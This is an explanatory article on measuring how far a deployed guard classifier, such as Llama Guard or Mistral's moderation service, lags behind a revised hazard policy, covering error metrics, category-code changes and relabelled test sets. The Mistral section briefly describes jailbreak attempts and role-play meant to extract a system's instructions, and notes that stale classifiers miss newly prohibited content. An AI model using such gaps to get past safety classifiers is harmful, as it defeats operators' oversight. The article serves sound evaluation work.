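# Measuring how far a deployed guard classifier has fallen behind a revised hazard policy

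## What a guard classifier learns from a policy, and how it becomes stale

A guard classifier is a model that labels prompts to an AI system, or the system's responses, as safe or unsafe, often with a hazard category. Companies that offer chatbots and similar products use one to stop or divert harmful material. The classifier learns what counts as unsafe from a hazard policy, a set of written rules usually divided into a list of named categories called the hazard taxonomy. When a company revises its policy, the classifier keeps applying the version it was trained on until someone retrains or replaces it. Some of its labels then no longer match the rules, but nothing visibly breaks, because the labels look the same and arrive as fast as before.

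### Where it sits and what it returns

An operator can use a guard classifier to check what users ask an AI system, what the system answers, or both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and help while the AI system supplies them. Its classifier, which Meta released for anyone to download, does both tasks with a small change in its instructions. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Moderation*, describes a similar set-up, in which a single request returns separate moderation results for the input and the output. Other operators have the classifier judge the prompt and response together, which is the set-up that *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) studies.

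Llama Guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists codes for the violated categories. The probability of the first word also serves as a score. OpenAI's service returns an overall flag, plus a verdict and a score for each category.

The operator may then block the item, send it to a human reviewer or pass it to a slower and more capable model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the last option for biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a reasoning model reviews it. An outdated classifier at the start of such a chain would do disproportionate damage, because the reasoning model never reviews content the classifier doesn't flag.

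### From written rules to weights

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "operationalisation" for turning a policy into something that people and machines can apply. Policy staff write the rules. Somebody expands the rules into annotation guidelines, with definitions and borderline cases, which annotators use to label examples. Training then adjusts the model's weights, its numerical parameters, until its outputs fit the labels. Finally, engineers choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system treats an item as unsafe.

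Turning a policy into labels takes a good deal of interpretation. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) divided sexual content into levels to separate permitted medical and sex-education material from erotic material, which was not permitted. The written definitions did not settle every case, so the team held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous items and on disagreements between outside annotators and internal auditors, then rewrote the instructions. The labels therefore reflect both the policy and the rulings that particular people made on edge cases at a particular time.

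The number of labels behind a given rule can be small. For Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team (staff who normally attack models to find weaknesses) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and about three quarters of these were used for training. Under one rule, a reply to a user who expressed an intention to self-harm counted as inappropriate if it lacked links to health resources, even if it was entirely supportive. The whole self-harm category contained 96 responses. If Meta later decided to accept supportive replies without links, a developer would have to find the affected responses among those 96, relabel them and retrain the classifier.

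Llama Guard receives descriptions of its categories as part of its input, unlike traditional classifiers. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy text during training and has to infer the rules from what the items labelled unsafe have in common. Developers therefore cannot update it by editing the text of a rule. Retraining may not fully solve the problem either. Palla and colleagues observe that relabelling old data after a guideline revision is often impractical, which leaves developers training on a mixture of labels from different versions of the rules.

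The threshold is the part of this chain that an operator can change in an afternoon. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes a workflow in which the platform may remove content at once when the classifier's confidence is very high, and sends less certain cases to human reviewers. Meta raised this threshold in January 2025, saying its systems would need "a much higher degree of confidence" before taking content down (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But raising a threshold releases the items with the lowest scores, whatever they are about, and a new exemption may cover items with high scores.

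### Staleness and its lookalikes

Staleness is the part of a classifier's disagreement with the current policy caused by changes to the policy after training. Suppose the old policy permitted detailed lock-picking instructions and the revised one prohibits them. A classifier that passes such instructions becomes wrong without changing, because their reference label, which is the correct label under a specified version of the policy, has changed from safe to unsafe.

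General skill at spotting dangerous material gives a classifier only limited protection against becoming stale. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the rules when the rules changed.

A classifier can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to a revision. Mistakes under the old policy are the errors most commonly confused with staleness. Earlier versions of OpenAI's 2022 classifier marked the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, although the taxonomy explicitly permitted neutral references to a group. The model also mistook the bare phrase "all immigrants." for hate. Markov and colleagues suspected the training data was the cause, because 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were labeled unsafe. An evaluator who scores a classifier only against the new policy will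 count errors like these as staleness. Scoring the same items against the old policy identifies these errors, because the classifier gets them wrong under that policy too.

Traffic shift is a change in the content that reaches the classifier while the policy stays the same. Halevy and colleagues give the example of hate speech during the 2019 debate about migrants at the southern border of the United States, which used new words, such as "caravandals", that the enforcement systems did not recognize. The existing rule against attacking migrants already covered these posts. After a traffic shift, the old training labels are still correct and the developer needs to add new examples, but after a policy revision, some of the old labels are wrong.

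A classifier can also score poorly because it is tested against a policy it was never meant to enforce. Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic comments, has no self-harm category, so a poor result on self-harm would not show that it was out of date. When Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Perspective API, each did better on data labelled under its own taxonomy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's model scored 0.797 and Perspective API 0.691 for hateful content in OpenAI's test set. On the "toxic" label of a dataset from Jigsaw, Perspective API's developer, Perspective API scored 0.977 and OpenAI's model 0.930, though that label only approximately matched OpenAI's categories.

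Inan and colleagues point out that two policies can use identical categories and still draw the line within them in different places, so matching category names does not remove the difficulty. *CourtGuard* (2026) encountered this problem in public test sets. It audited items whose original labels contradicted its own policy definitions and attributed many of the conflicts to different policy assumptions, different units of annotation or real ambiguity, without treating the original labels as wrong.

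### Counting the errors

An evaluator compares the classifier's verdicts with the reference labels and counts four kinds of item: unsafe and flagged, unsafe and passed, safe and flagged, and safe and passed. The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

- Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the classifier flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it drops sharply if either one is low.
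- The false-positive rate is the share of truly safe items that the classifier flags.

Sandoval and Topcu add adherence, the share of traffic on which the verdict matches the deployer's policy.

"Truly unsafe" always means unsafe under a stated version of the policy. The hypothetical example below compares one classifier's scores on the same 1,000 items under the old and revised policies. The revision prohibits 40 items that the old policy permitted, and the classifier flagged 4 of them. The revision also permits 20 items that the old policy prohibited, and the classifier flagged 18 of those.

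| | Against the old policy | Against the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged | 90 | 76 |
| Unsafe, passed | 10 | 44 |
| Safe, flagged | 18 | 32 |
| Safe, passed | 882 | 848 |
| Recall | 90/100 = 90.0% | 76/120 = 63.3% |
| Precision | 90/108 = 83.3% | 76/108 = 70.4% |
| F1 | 86.5% | 66.7% |
| False-positive rate | 18/900 = 2.0% | 32/880 = 3.6% |
| Adherence | 97.2% | 92.4% |

The classifier flags the same 108 items in both columns, so an operator who watches only the block rate would see no change. Adherence falls by less than five points while recall falls by almost 27, because most items are safe under both policies and the classifier correctly passes them. Unsafe items are even rarer in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, and warn that plain agreement rates can look arbitrarily high when unsafe items are so rare.

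A large policy revision can limit how accurate an unchanged classifier can be. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduced a dataset of 50,000 social-media notes in which a policy change altered the labels of 10,000. A model that reproduced every old label would match only 80% of the new ones. The labels cover four risk levels, so some of the changes may be differences of degree, and the proportion of changed labels reflects how the dataset was built as much as the effect of real revisions.

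### Which revision produces which error

Sandoval and Topcu point out that a wrong safe verdict always means a missed violation, while a wrong unsafe verdict always means something harmless was blocked. Whether a revision tightens or loosens the policy therefore predicts which of these errors a classifier trained on the old policy will make.

When a policy adds a category, the classifier misses newly prohibited items because they were labeled safe in training, or not labeled at all, and it has no code for them. It may still catch a few that resemble an older hazard. OpenAI added harm categories to its moderation service with a newer model, announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. According to a post on the company's developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, the service returned the new "illicit" category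 only if the developer's request named the newer model. A customer who didn't change that setting would not have received the new category.

Widening an existing rule also causes misses, mostly on content just outside the old rule. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, Facebook updated its guidance to have reviewers apply an existing rule on imminent physical harm to posts about bogus treatments. Sandoval and Topcu offer some evidence on the size of the effect. They added a policy clause that counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the response contains nothing explicitly harmful. On one of the two datasets tested, two classifiers whose training covered only content categories had recall about twelve points lower on this clause than on the clauses they had learned. WildGuard, whose training did cover it, reached a recall of 0.91.

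That contrast suggests that much of the gap comes from missing training rather than any special difficulty of the clause, but it does not prove it, because the three classifiers also differ in other ways. A language model produced the reference labels, and it agreed well but imperfectly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.838, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Narrowing a rule or adding an exemption to it causes an existing classifier to produce false positives. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Meta began allowing users to call gay people mentally ill, while still prohibiting other slurs and Holocaust denial. A classifier trained on the earlier rules would keep flagging the newly permitted statements. The operator could not fix this by switching off the hate-speech category, because most of its rules still applied.

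Removing a whole category also causes false positives, but it is probably the easiest revision to handle. If the classifier reports categories separately, the operator can ignore the removed category's code while still blocking items that also violate another rule. Llama Guard's developers trained it for this by deleting violated categories from the input and changing the label to safe. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) says Llama Guard can exempt categories, but that structural changes to its taxonomy require retraining.

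Splitting one category into two, or merging two into one, may change the category codes without changing any safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Recall and the false-positive rate then stay the same, but reports by category become inaccurate. The change also breaks any software that acts on the codes, such as a program that shows crisis resources when it receives the self-harm code.

### The Facebook case

The problem of changing policy definitions predates today's guard classifiers. In their 2020 survey, Halevy and colleagues, then at Facebook, discussed the platform's rules on political advertising. Advertisers who wanted to run ads about elections or social issues had to confirm their identity and location, attach a "Paid for by" disclaimer and allow the ads to be kept in a public library for seven years. Classifying an ad as political therefore had significant consequences for the advertiser, and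 the definition often changed. A revision could change the classification of an ad for solar panels or an ad from a non-political group calling for action on climate change.

One such change could require retraining several classifiers, which was hard to do quickly in such a complex system. The company therefore had to choose between delaying enforcement of the new rule, enforcing it quickly and accepting mistakes, or relying heavily on human reviewers to classify the ads properly. Delay keeps the classifiers consistent with the rule in force, but the company has already decided to replace that rule. Human review costs the most per item, and enough reviewers may not be available; the same survey mentions a sudden drop in available reviewers during the pandemic.

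Five years later, *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) still described keeping advertising classifiers up to date without losing quality as a significant challenge. Models that read the policy each time they judge an item can avoid retraining, and OpenAI released two of them in October 2025. But OpenAI says that these models take more time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

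## Comparing the old policy with the new one, clause by clause

An evaluator needs to know what a revision changed before choosing test examples. The simplest way to find out is to make a table that pairs each clause of the current policy with the nearest category the classifier learned and marks the kind of change. This requires no access to the classifier's training data, but the evaluator needs to know exactly which classifier is running and which policy its developer used.

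### Recording what is deployed

A product name may cover more than one classifier. Llama Guard 3, for example, includes two models that read text, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model that also reads images. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists 14 hazard categories, while *Llama-Guard-3-1B* and *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* list 13. The 8B model also comes in a compressed form, which had slightly lower recall on non-English responses in Meta's tests (0.785 against 0.805).

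Hosted services need the same care. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* uses the dated model name omni-moderation-2024-09-26, but OpenAI's developer guide uses omni-moderation-latest. The "latest" name can point to a different model later, so an evaluator who finds it in the operator's code should also record the date of each request.

The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each item, can change a verdict even when the policy stays the same. The template that Meta published for the first Llama Guard covers the user's or the AI system's messages in a conversation, while the one in Meta's *Llama Guard 2* covers only the last message. If a user asks how to build a bomb and then changes the subject to gardening, the first template makes an unsafe verdict more likely and the second a safe one, although the rule on bombs is the same. The template also contains the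 list of categories, which operators can edit, so the evaluator should save the full text that the operator's software sends.

The next items to compare are the threshold and any rules that run after the model. When Meta evaluated Llama Guard 2, it treated an item as unsafe if the model's score reached 0.5. Mozilla.ai documents a software wrapper for Llama Guard 3 that instead fails an item if the generated text contains the word "unsafe". The wrapper returns no score, so its users have no threshold to adjust.

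Some rules block requests for reasons unrelated to the policy. Mistral AI's guide to its moderation service, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, describes a setting that blocks a request whenever the service fails. These requests count toward the block rate even though the classifier never judged them.

### Recovering the policy it learned

A model card, which a developer publishes alongside a model, usually gives category names and short definitions. Annotation guidelines are better evidence because they shape the training labels more directly. The default category list in the prompt template shows what the developer expected the classifier to read at run time.

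A classifier's paper and its prompt template can state different policies. In the first Llama Guard paper, Inan and colleagues prohibited statements that help people "illegally produce, transfer, or consume" regulated substances, including alcohol. The policy in Meta's prompt template prohibits encouraging or assisting the consumption of those substances, without the word "illegally". Read literally, only the template prohibits encouraging an adult to have a glass of wine.

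Llama Guard 2 has similar discrepancies between its model card and Meta's prompt documentation. The card defines sexual content as responses that contain erotica, while the longer description in the prompt documentation also covers depictions of nude adults. The card's definition of specialized advice includes claims that dangerous activities or objects are safe, but the prompt description omits such claims.

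If nobody can supply the annotation guidelines, the evaluator should put both readings in the table, because choosing the one that matches the current policy would hide a possible change.

The table should also include what each policy permits. The first Llama Guard's policy listed what an AI system could do as well as what it should not do. For instance, it allowed the system to discuss the arguments for and against owning firearms. The later model cards define only what is unsafe. The permissions may have been left out just for brevity, but if an operator's new policy omits an explicit exemption that was in the old one, the evaluator needs to ask whether the exemption still applies.

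Training examples reused from earlier versions may also have labels that are wrong under the new policy. For Llama Guard 2, Meta started with the first version's training set and relabeled it under the new taxonomy. For Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta used the English data from Llama Guard and collected more data for the new categories, but it doesn't say in the model card whether anyone searched the older examples for defamation or false election information. If nobody did, some examples that violate those rules may be labeled safe. Llama Guard 4's training data includes data from two of the Llama Guard 3 models, so it could contain the same mistakes.

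### Marking the changes

The evaluator then breaks the current policy into clauses that each make one decision, finds the nearest trained category for each, and gives it one of these marks:

- Unchanged: the clause prohibits the same content as before.
- Widened: it prohibits more.
- Narrowed: it prohibits less, often because of a new exemption.
- New: no trained category covers the subject.
- Removed: a trained category has no counterpart in the current policy.
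- Renamed: the content is the same, but its name, code or grouping differs. This includes splitting a category or merging two.

A table built only from the current policy will not show clauses that were removed, so the evaluator also has to check the trained categories for any that have no current clause.

A whole category is often too broad to mark simply as "changed", because its clauses can change in different directions. Between the first two versions of Llama Guard, the self-harm category became looser in some respects and stricter in others. Llama Guard 2's definition covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm, so it would permit the supportive replies without health links that the first policy prohibited. It also names disordered eating, which the first policy did not. Someone who kept the first classifier but adopted the second policy should therefore expect false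 positives on supportive replies and possible misses on eating disorders.

### Llama Guard from the first version to the fourth

Meta's first Llama Guard had six categories. For later versions, Meta adopted a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The table below lists the code that each version returns for each hazard. The entries for the first version are the nearest matches by content, and several are partial.

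| Hazard | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | O1, O3 | S1 | S1 |
| Non-violent crimes | O3, O4, O5 | S2 | S2 |
| Sex-related crimes | O3 | S3 | S3 |
| Child sexual exploitation | O2 | S4 | S4 |
| Defamation | None | None | S5 |
| Specialized advice | None | S5 | S6 |
| Privacy | None | S6 | S7 |
| Intellectual property | None | S7 | S8 |
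| Indiscriminate weapons | O4 | S8 | S9 |
| Hate | O1 | S9 | S10 |
| Suicide and self-harm | O6 | S10 | S11 |
| Sexual content | O2 | S11 | S12 |
| Elections | None | None | S13 |
| Code interpreter abuse | None | None | S14 |

Llama Guard 2's policy has eleven categories, and the first version had six. Only three of the eleven, specialized advice, privacy and intellectual property, cover subjects that had no counterpart in the first version. The other eight mostly divide the earlier subjects differently. For example, "Violence and Hate" became two categories. An evaluator who compared only the number of categories would count five additions and overestimate how much of the policy was new to the first classifier.

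Llama Guard 3 8B added defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse (attempts to misuse a tool that runs code for an AI system). Meta had left the first two out of Llama Guard 2 because judging them requires current facts and a way to check whether a statement is true. With Llama Guard 3, Meta still warned that these two might need up-to-date knowledge, and it recommended more complex systems for products that are highly sensitive to these hazards. So a trained category is weak evidence that the classifier handles the corresponding policy clause well.

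Llama Guard 4 added no categories to those in the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, but it has a code interpreter category (S14) that the 11B version lacks. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 4 describes it as a drop-in replacement for both versions, which isn't quite true of the 11B model's category list. The default list can also vary within a generation. The Llama Guard 3 documentation gives a shared list that stops at S13 and tells developers to use the 8B model if they need S14.

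The code S10 stands for suicide and self-harm in Llama Guard 2 but for hate in Llama Guard 3 and 4. Meta inserted defamation at S5, which moved every later category down by one, so all seven codes from S5 to S11 now refer to a different category.

An evaluator who compared S10 results before and after an upgrade from Llama Guard 2 would be comparing self-harm with hate. A sudden rise in S10 could simply mean that a product receives more hateful content than content about self-harm. The upgrade could also harm users, because software that shows crisis resources on receiving S10 would now show them for hateful content and not for self-harm.

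The category definitions changed less than the codes. All eleven definitions in Llama Guard 2's model card appear word for word in the card for Llama Guard 3 8B. An evaluator can avoid mismatched codes by converting each code to its category name before combining results, using the list for the version that produced it.

For the first Llama Guard, even the version number isn't enough to tell what a category code means. Inan and colleagues shuffled the category numbers during training so that the model would not memorise them. A code therefore refers to a position in the operator's list, and reordering the list changes what the codes mean. The same code can also mean different things at different companies. In the prompt for one of its guard models, NVIDIA uses S10 for harassment and S6 for suicide and self-harm.

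In the model cards for Llama Guard 2 and 3 8B, Meta cautions against simple comparisons between guard models because each follows its own policy and should do better on test data aligned with that policy. Meta attributed the first Llama Guard's lower score on the newer test set (an F1 of 0.665, against 0.915 for Llama Guard 2) to the expansion in categories. Staleness probably explains some of that gap, but Llama Guard 2 also uses a newer underlying language model, and we can't separate the two effects from these scores alone. For Llama Guard 4, according to the model card hosted by NVIDIA, Meta left out comparisons with competitors because their policies generally don't match.

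A common standard only reduces this problem, because standards also change. Llama Guard 3 follows an early MLCommons taxonomy of 13 hazards, with a separate category for elections. *AILuminate*, which introduces version 1.0 of the consortium's benchmark, has 12 categories and puts election advice under specialized advice. Someone who knows only that a classifier and a policy both follow "MLCommons" could easily mark every clause as unchanged.

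The evaluator has to compare the category lists and definitions, because a new version number doesn't show whether the hazards changed. For example, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports the addition of French, which changes the languages tested rather than the hazards.

### Mistral's 2026 revision

Mistral AI's moderation service is an example of a deployed product whose categories changed. It had nine categories when it launched in November 2024, according to Gülen (2024) in *Mistral launches customizable content moderation API*. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) dates the next model, which has 11 categories, to March 1, 2026. The company deprecated the old model on March 31.

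Suppose a customer adopts the 2026 categories as its policy while its software still calls the 2024 model. The old definitions below come from *Mistral Moderation 2411*, Mistral AI's reference page for that model, and the new ones come from Mistral AI's current guide.

| Current clause | Nearest category in the 2024 model | Mark | Content to examine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and Criminal (two categories) | Dangerous and Criminal Content | Renamed by a split; possibly widened | News reports and fiction that describe a crime without promoting it |
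| Jailbreaking | None | New | Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules |
| Self-Harm | Self-Harm | Possibly widened | Statements of intent and dangerous challenges |
| Health | Health | Unchanged | A sample of requests for tailored medical advice, as a check |

Mistral says it replaced the combined category with two and added a jailbreaking category. The two changes marked "possibly widened" are less certain. The old definition of dangerous and criminal content covers material that "promotes" illegal or extremely hazardous behaviour, while the new definitions cover material that "describes or promotes" it. Read literally, the new wording also covers an ordinary report of a burglary. The new self-harm definition also mentions statements of intent and dangerous challenges, which the old one does not.

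But the old page gives only one sentence for most categories, while the current guide often gives several. Mistral may have shortened the old definitions when it turned the page into a reference for a retired model. The evaluator would need a copy of the 2024 definitions or an answer from Mistral to settle the question. Until then, those rows should stay marked as uncertain, and the evaluator should include examples of both kinds in the test set.

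The split also shows why results under old names cannot always be converted to new ones. One of Mistral's sample inputs, which proposes planning "to take over the world", scores 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content, but the score does not show whether the text now belongs under Dangerous, Criminal or both. An evaluator can combine results for the two new categories and compare them with the old one, provided that items flagged under both are counted only once. Dividing old results between the new categories requires someone to label the items again.

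Even the provider's documentation may be out of date. In Mistral's current guide, one sample request names the 2026 model, but the sample response beneath it lists the nine old categories. Another sample there lists all eleven. An evaluator should therefore send a live request and save the response.

A customer's own settings can also keep the old policy in place after an upgrade. Mistral lets customers set a threshold for each category and ignore every category they haven't listed. A customer who ignores unlisted categories and reuses the old list would get no jailbreaking check from the new model. The old thresholds may not suit the new scores either. Mistral warns that customers who rely on category scores might have to recalibrate their policies when it changes the underlying model.

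### What the table cannot show

The people who enforce a clause can change what they think it covers without changing its wording, as happened with Facebook's physical-harm rule during the pandemic. Comparing the written rule before and after would not have revealed that change. The evaluator should therefore ask policy staff for rulings and changes to reviewer guidance made since the classifier was trained, and should test some content from clauses marked "unchanged".

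Clauses marked "new" raise the opposite problem, because a classifier may already catch some of the content they cover under a related category. Many people who try to jailbreak an AI system want something that was already prohibited, such as instructions for a crime, and Mistral's 2024 model might flag those attempts as dangerous and criminal content. It is less likely to flag an elaborate role-play meant only to make the system reveal its instructions. If the test set contained only the first kind of attempt, the old model would appear to cover a rule it was never trained on.

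Whether an item flagged under the wrong category counts as caught depends on what the operator does with the verdict. Inan and colleagues counted an item as caught if a moderation service flagged it under any category, and Meta ignored wrong categories when it calculated how often Llama Guard 2 missed each hazard. This is reasonable if the operator blocks all unsafe content in the same way. But if the operator sends self-harm to a crisis team and fraud to investigators, an item with the wrong category may reach the wrong people, so the evaluator should score the category as well as the overall verdict.

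The number of changed rows also doesn't indicate how many verdicts will be wrong. Three of Llama Guard 3 8B's 14 categories (21%) are new, but one of them, elections, might account for almost none of a coding assistant's traffic and a large share of a news chatbot's in the week before a vote. To estimate the effect on a particular product, the evaluator has to label real traffic under both versions of the policy.

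## Building a test set labelled under both policies

In a paired test set, every item has two reference labels, one under the old policy and one under the new. If the labels differ, the cause is either the revision or a labelling mistake. If an evaluator instead compared last year's score on last year's test set with this year's score on a new one, both the policy and the content would have changed, and the evaluator could not tell staleness from traffic shift. The evaluator also needs the old label to separate stale errors from mistakes the classifier was already making.

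Pinterest uses this kind of paired relabelling. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of items labelled by the company's subject-matter experts. When the policy changes, the experts relabel the same items, and the company keeps both the old and new labels. Before anyone changes a classifier, the company can compare the two to see how many items moved from each label to each other label.

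Tian and colleagues then score every classifier and human reviewer against the new labels only. They consider this enough to detect when a classifier or reviewer has got worse, because the overall score would fall. These scores show whether a classifier meets the current policy, but they do not separate stale errors from older mistakes. Since the old labels already exist, the evaluator may as well score against both sets.

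A test set labelled under both policies needs each item's old label, which some annotation projects discard. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, changed its guidelines partly because the first definition of gendered content did not properly cover men attacked with slurs for women. Annotators relabelled the earlier items, and *ALTO* kept only the latest label. That makes the corpus consistent, but nobody can use it to measure how the new guidelines changed the labels. Pinterest avoids this problem by tying each label to a fixed version of the policy.

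### Finding the items a revision affects

Most items keep the same label after a revision, so a random sample contains few whose label changes. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two searches for past cases that a policy change may affect. The first uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for items with similar meanings. The evaluator embeds examples of what the revised rule covers and retrieves the nearest items. The second is a keyword search for the main people or subjects in the rule. Moderators then read the results and decide which labels change.

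Embedding searches and keyword searches miss different things. For example, Mistral's current self-harm category mentions dangerous challenges. An embedding search that starts from known challenges might find a new one that doesn't have a name yet. A keyword search for a challenge's name might find a school newsletter warning parents about it, which is useful for testing whether the classifier blocks too much.

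Searching for posts similar to ones already moderated can save a lot of labelling. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Of 1,000 random posts, 2.7% were unsafe. Of the 1,000 unmoderated posts most similar to ones Bluesky had moderated, 34.6% were unsafe. At those rates, an evaluator would have to label about 3,700 random posts to find 100 unsafe ones, but only about 290 of the similar posts.

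The same study shows that a badly chosen sample can make a score meaningless. Bluesky's moderation system had an F1 of 0.22 on the random posts, 0.91 on posts it had already moderated and 0 on similar posts it had not moderated. The last two scores mostly reflect how the researchers chose the posts, because the system had flagged all of the moderated posts and none of the similar ones.

A test set of newly permitted items drawn from the log of blocked content would give a false-positive rate of 100%, because the classifier flagged every item in that log. An evaluator could easily make this mistake, since the old policy prohibited these items and the log is the obvious place to find them. The log is still a good source of examples to search with, as long as the search covers all traffic. For newly prohibited items, policy staff may have to write the first examples.

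### Adding ordinary traffic

Because a search finds only what the evaluator thought to look for, the test set should also include a random sample of ordinary traffic. This sample can turn up flips (items whose labels differ between the two policies) that the clause-by-clause comparison missed, and it is the simplest way to estimate how common flips are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar sample that Pinterest collects for another purpose. Each day, Pinterest sends a random subsample of the day's sampled items to human reviewers, who check the labels that an AI model assigned.

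The evaluator should record how each item entered the test set and report the groups separately. Suppose 200 of 500 items found by targeted search have different labels under the two policies, but only 5 of 1,000 randomly sampled items do. The 200 are useful for studying how the classifier handles affected content, while the random sample provides an estimate of how common such content is, about 0.5% of traffic. Pooling the two groups would inflate that estimate to almost 14%.

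Pinterest also fills gaps in its golden set by using a model to estimate, from each candidate's embedding, how likely the candidate is to belong to the existing set. The experts give priority to the least likely candidates. To measure coverage, the company sorts images into 256 clusters by content and calculates the share of clusters that the golden set covers. It compares the set's mix of clusters with that of live traffic using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for completely different ones. A high value means that an average over the set does not describe the product, though such a value is acceptable in a set that deliberately contains many rare cases.

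### Assigning the labels

Annotators need the written policy and an instruction to apply it even where they disagree with it. *PolicyShiftGuard* instructed annotators to judge only what was visible in the image under the policy text supplied, and not by personal preference or a general idea of safety. Such an instruction matters more with paired labels, because the same people may have spent years enforcing the old rule.

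Annotators should not see the classifier's verdict, which could sway them. *Digital Guardians* (2025) ran GPT-4o three times on each item in a test set of reader comments from German newspapers. Where the model's majority verdict differed from the existing label, three annotators relabelled the comment independently and blind. They confirmed the model's label in only about 64% of these cases, which gives an idea of how many errors a model's suggestions can introduce.

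The model still influenced the labels despite blind labelling, because the annotators rechecked only comments on which GPT-4o disagreed with the existing label. They never reviewed mistakes that GPT-4o and the label shared. An evaluator who rechecked only a guard classifier's apparent errors would have the same problem. Each corrected label would turn an apparent error into a correct verdict, while label mistakes that favoured the classifier would remain, so its score could only rise.

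It is less clear whether annotators should see the old label when they assign the new one. If they see it, they may leave it unchanged out of habit and miss a flip. Hiding it may create false flips, because annotators can disagree with the earlier label for reasons unrelated to the revision. One solution is to have different people assign the two labels and a third person review every apparent flip and name the policy clause responsible. The third person should also review a random sample of items that did not flip.

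It also helps to label some items twice under the old policy. If 3% of the labels change, the evaluator can expect roughly that rate of change from inconsistency alone when comparing labels under the two policies. Even a rate this small can distort the estimate when the revision itself changes few labels.

A second annotator should review at least a sample of the labels, but agreement between two people does not show that they are right. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a set of 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety, two annotators agreed on 511 posts. When reviewers checked those 511 labels against the guidelines, they changed 120, almost a quarter, and 57 of the changes came from a single rule about news reports. Tian and colleagues treat high agreement with low accuracy as a sign that the annotators share a misunderstanding of the policy.

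The review in *Beyond the Keyword* had weaknesses too. The first author proposed a label for every post, and the same two people reviewed them all. The paper acknowledges that these proposals may have influenced the final labels. For the 489 posts on which the annotators disagreed, nobody recorded reasons for the final decision, so readers can see which labels changed but not why. In a paired test set, the evaluator needs those reasons to tell whether a label changed because of a new exemption or because an old mistake was corrected.

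Researchers commonly ask a third person to settle disagreements between two annotators. Majumdar and colleagues used this method, and their first two annotators reached a kappa of 0.813. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) calls a kappa of 0.6 acceptable but generally recommends at least 0.8.

Agreement can be much lower on borderline items. Two of the Bluesky researchers judged which of two AI models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, and their kappa was only 0.27. Choosing between two decisions is a different task from labelling, but small policy revisions also tend to flip borderline items, so the evaluator should report agreement on flipped items separately. If the annotators still disagree, policy staff should decide what the clause means, and the evaluator should apply that decision to every similar item. Items that policy staff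 cannot settle are better kept in a separate group.

### Human labels and model labels

An AI model can label far more items than people can for the same money. Tian and colleagues report that when Pinterest estimated how common prohibited content was, using a model instead of the majority vote of three people cut costs more than thirtyfold.

The savings can come with less accurate labels. On Pinterest's golden set for adult content, a majority of three non-expert reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. The best combination of model and prompt, which used GPT-5, was 0.9 points more accurate than the single reviewer, and the other seven combinations were 3.2 to 10.9 points less accurate. Changing the wording of the prompt moved GPT-5's recall from 10.3 points below the single reviewer's to 13.5 points above it.

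Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to label two public datasets under a written policy, then compared its labels with the datasets' human labels. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so readers can calculate the agreement expected by chance from their figures.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 16,422 | 11,708 |
| Observed agreement | 92.0% | 93.0% |
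| Chance agreement (calculated) | about 50% | about 70% |
| Kappa | 0.838 | 0.766 |

GPT-5-Nano agreed with people slightly more often on WildGuardMix, but its kappa was lower there because more agreement would be expected by chance. Only the PKU-SafeRLHF figure meets the recommended minimum of 0.8.

Disagreement of 7% or 8% is large compared with the errors an evaluator may be trying to measure. On WildGuardMix, the WildGuard classifier disagreed with GPT-5-Nano's labels on 6.8% of items but with the human labels on 1.3%. The 1.3% may understate WildGuard's errors, because WildGuard was trained on this dataset. Some of the disagreement between GPT-5-Nano and the human labels may reflect different policies rather than error, since the human labels came with the datasets, while GPT-5-Nano applied a policy that Sandoval and Topcu supplied.

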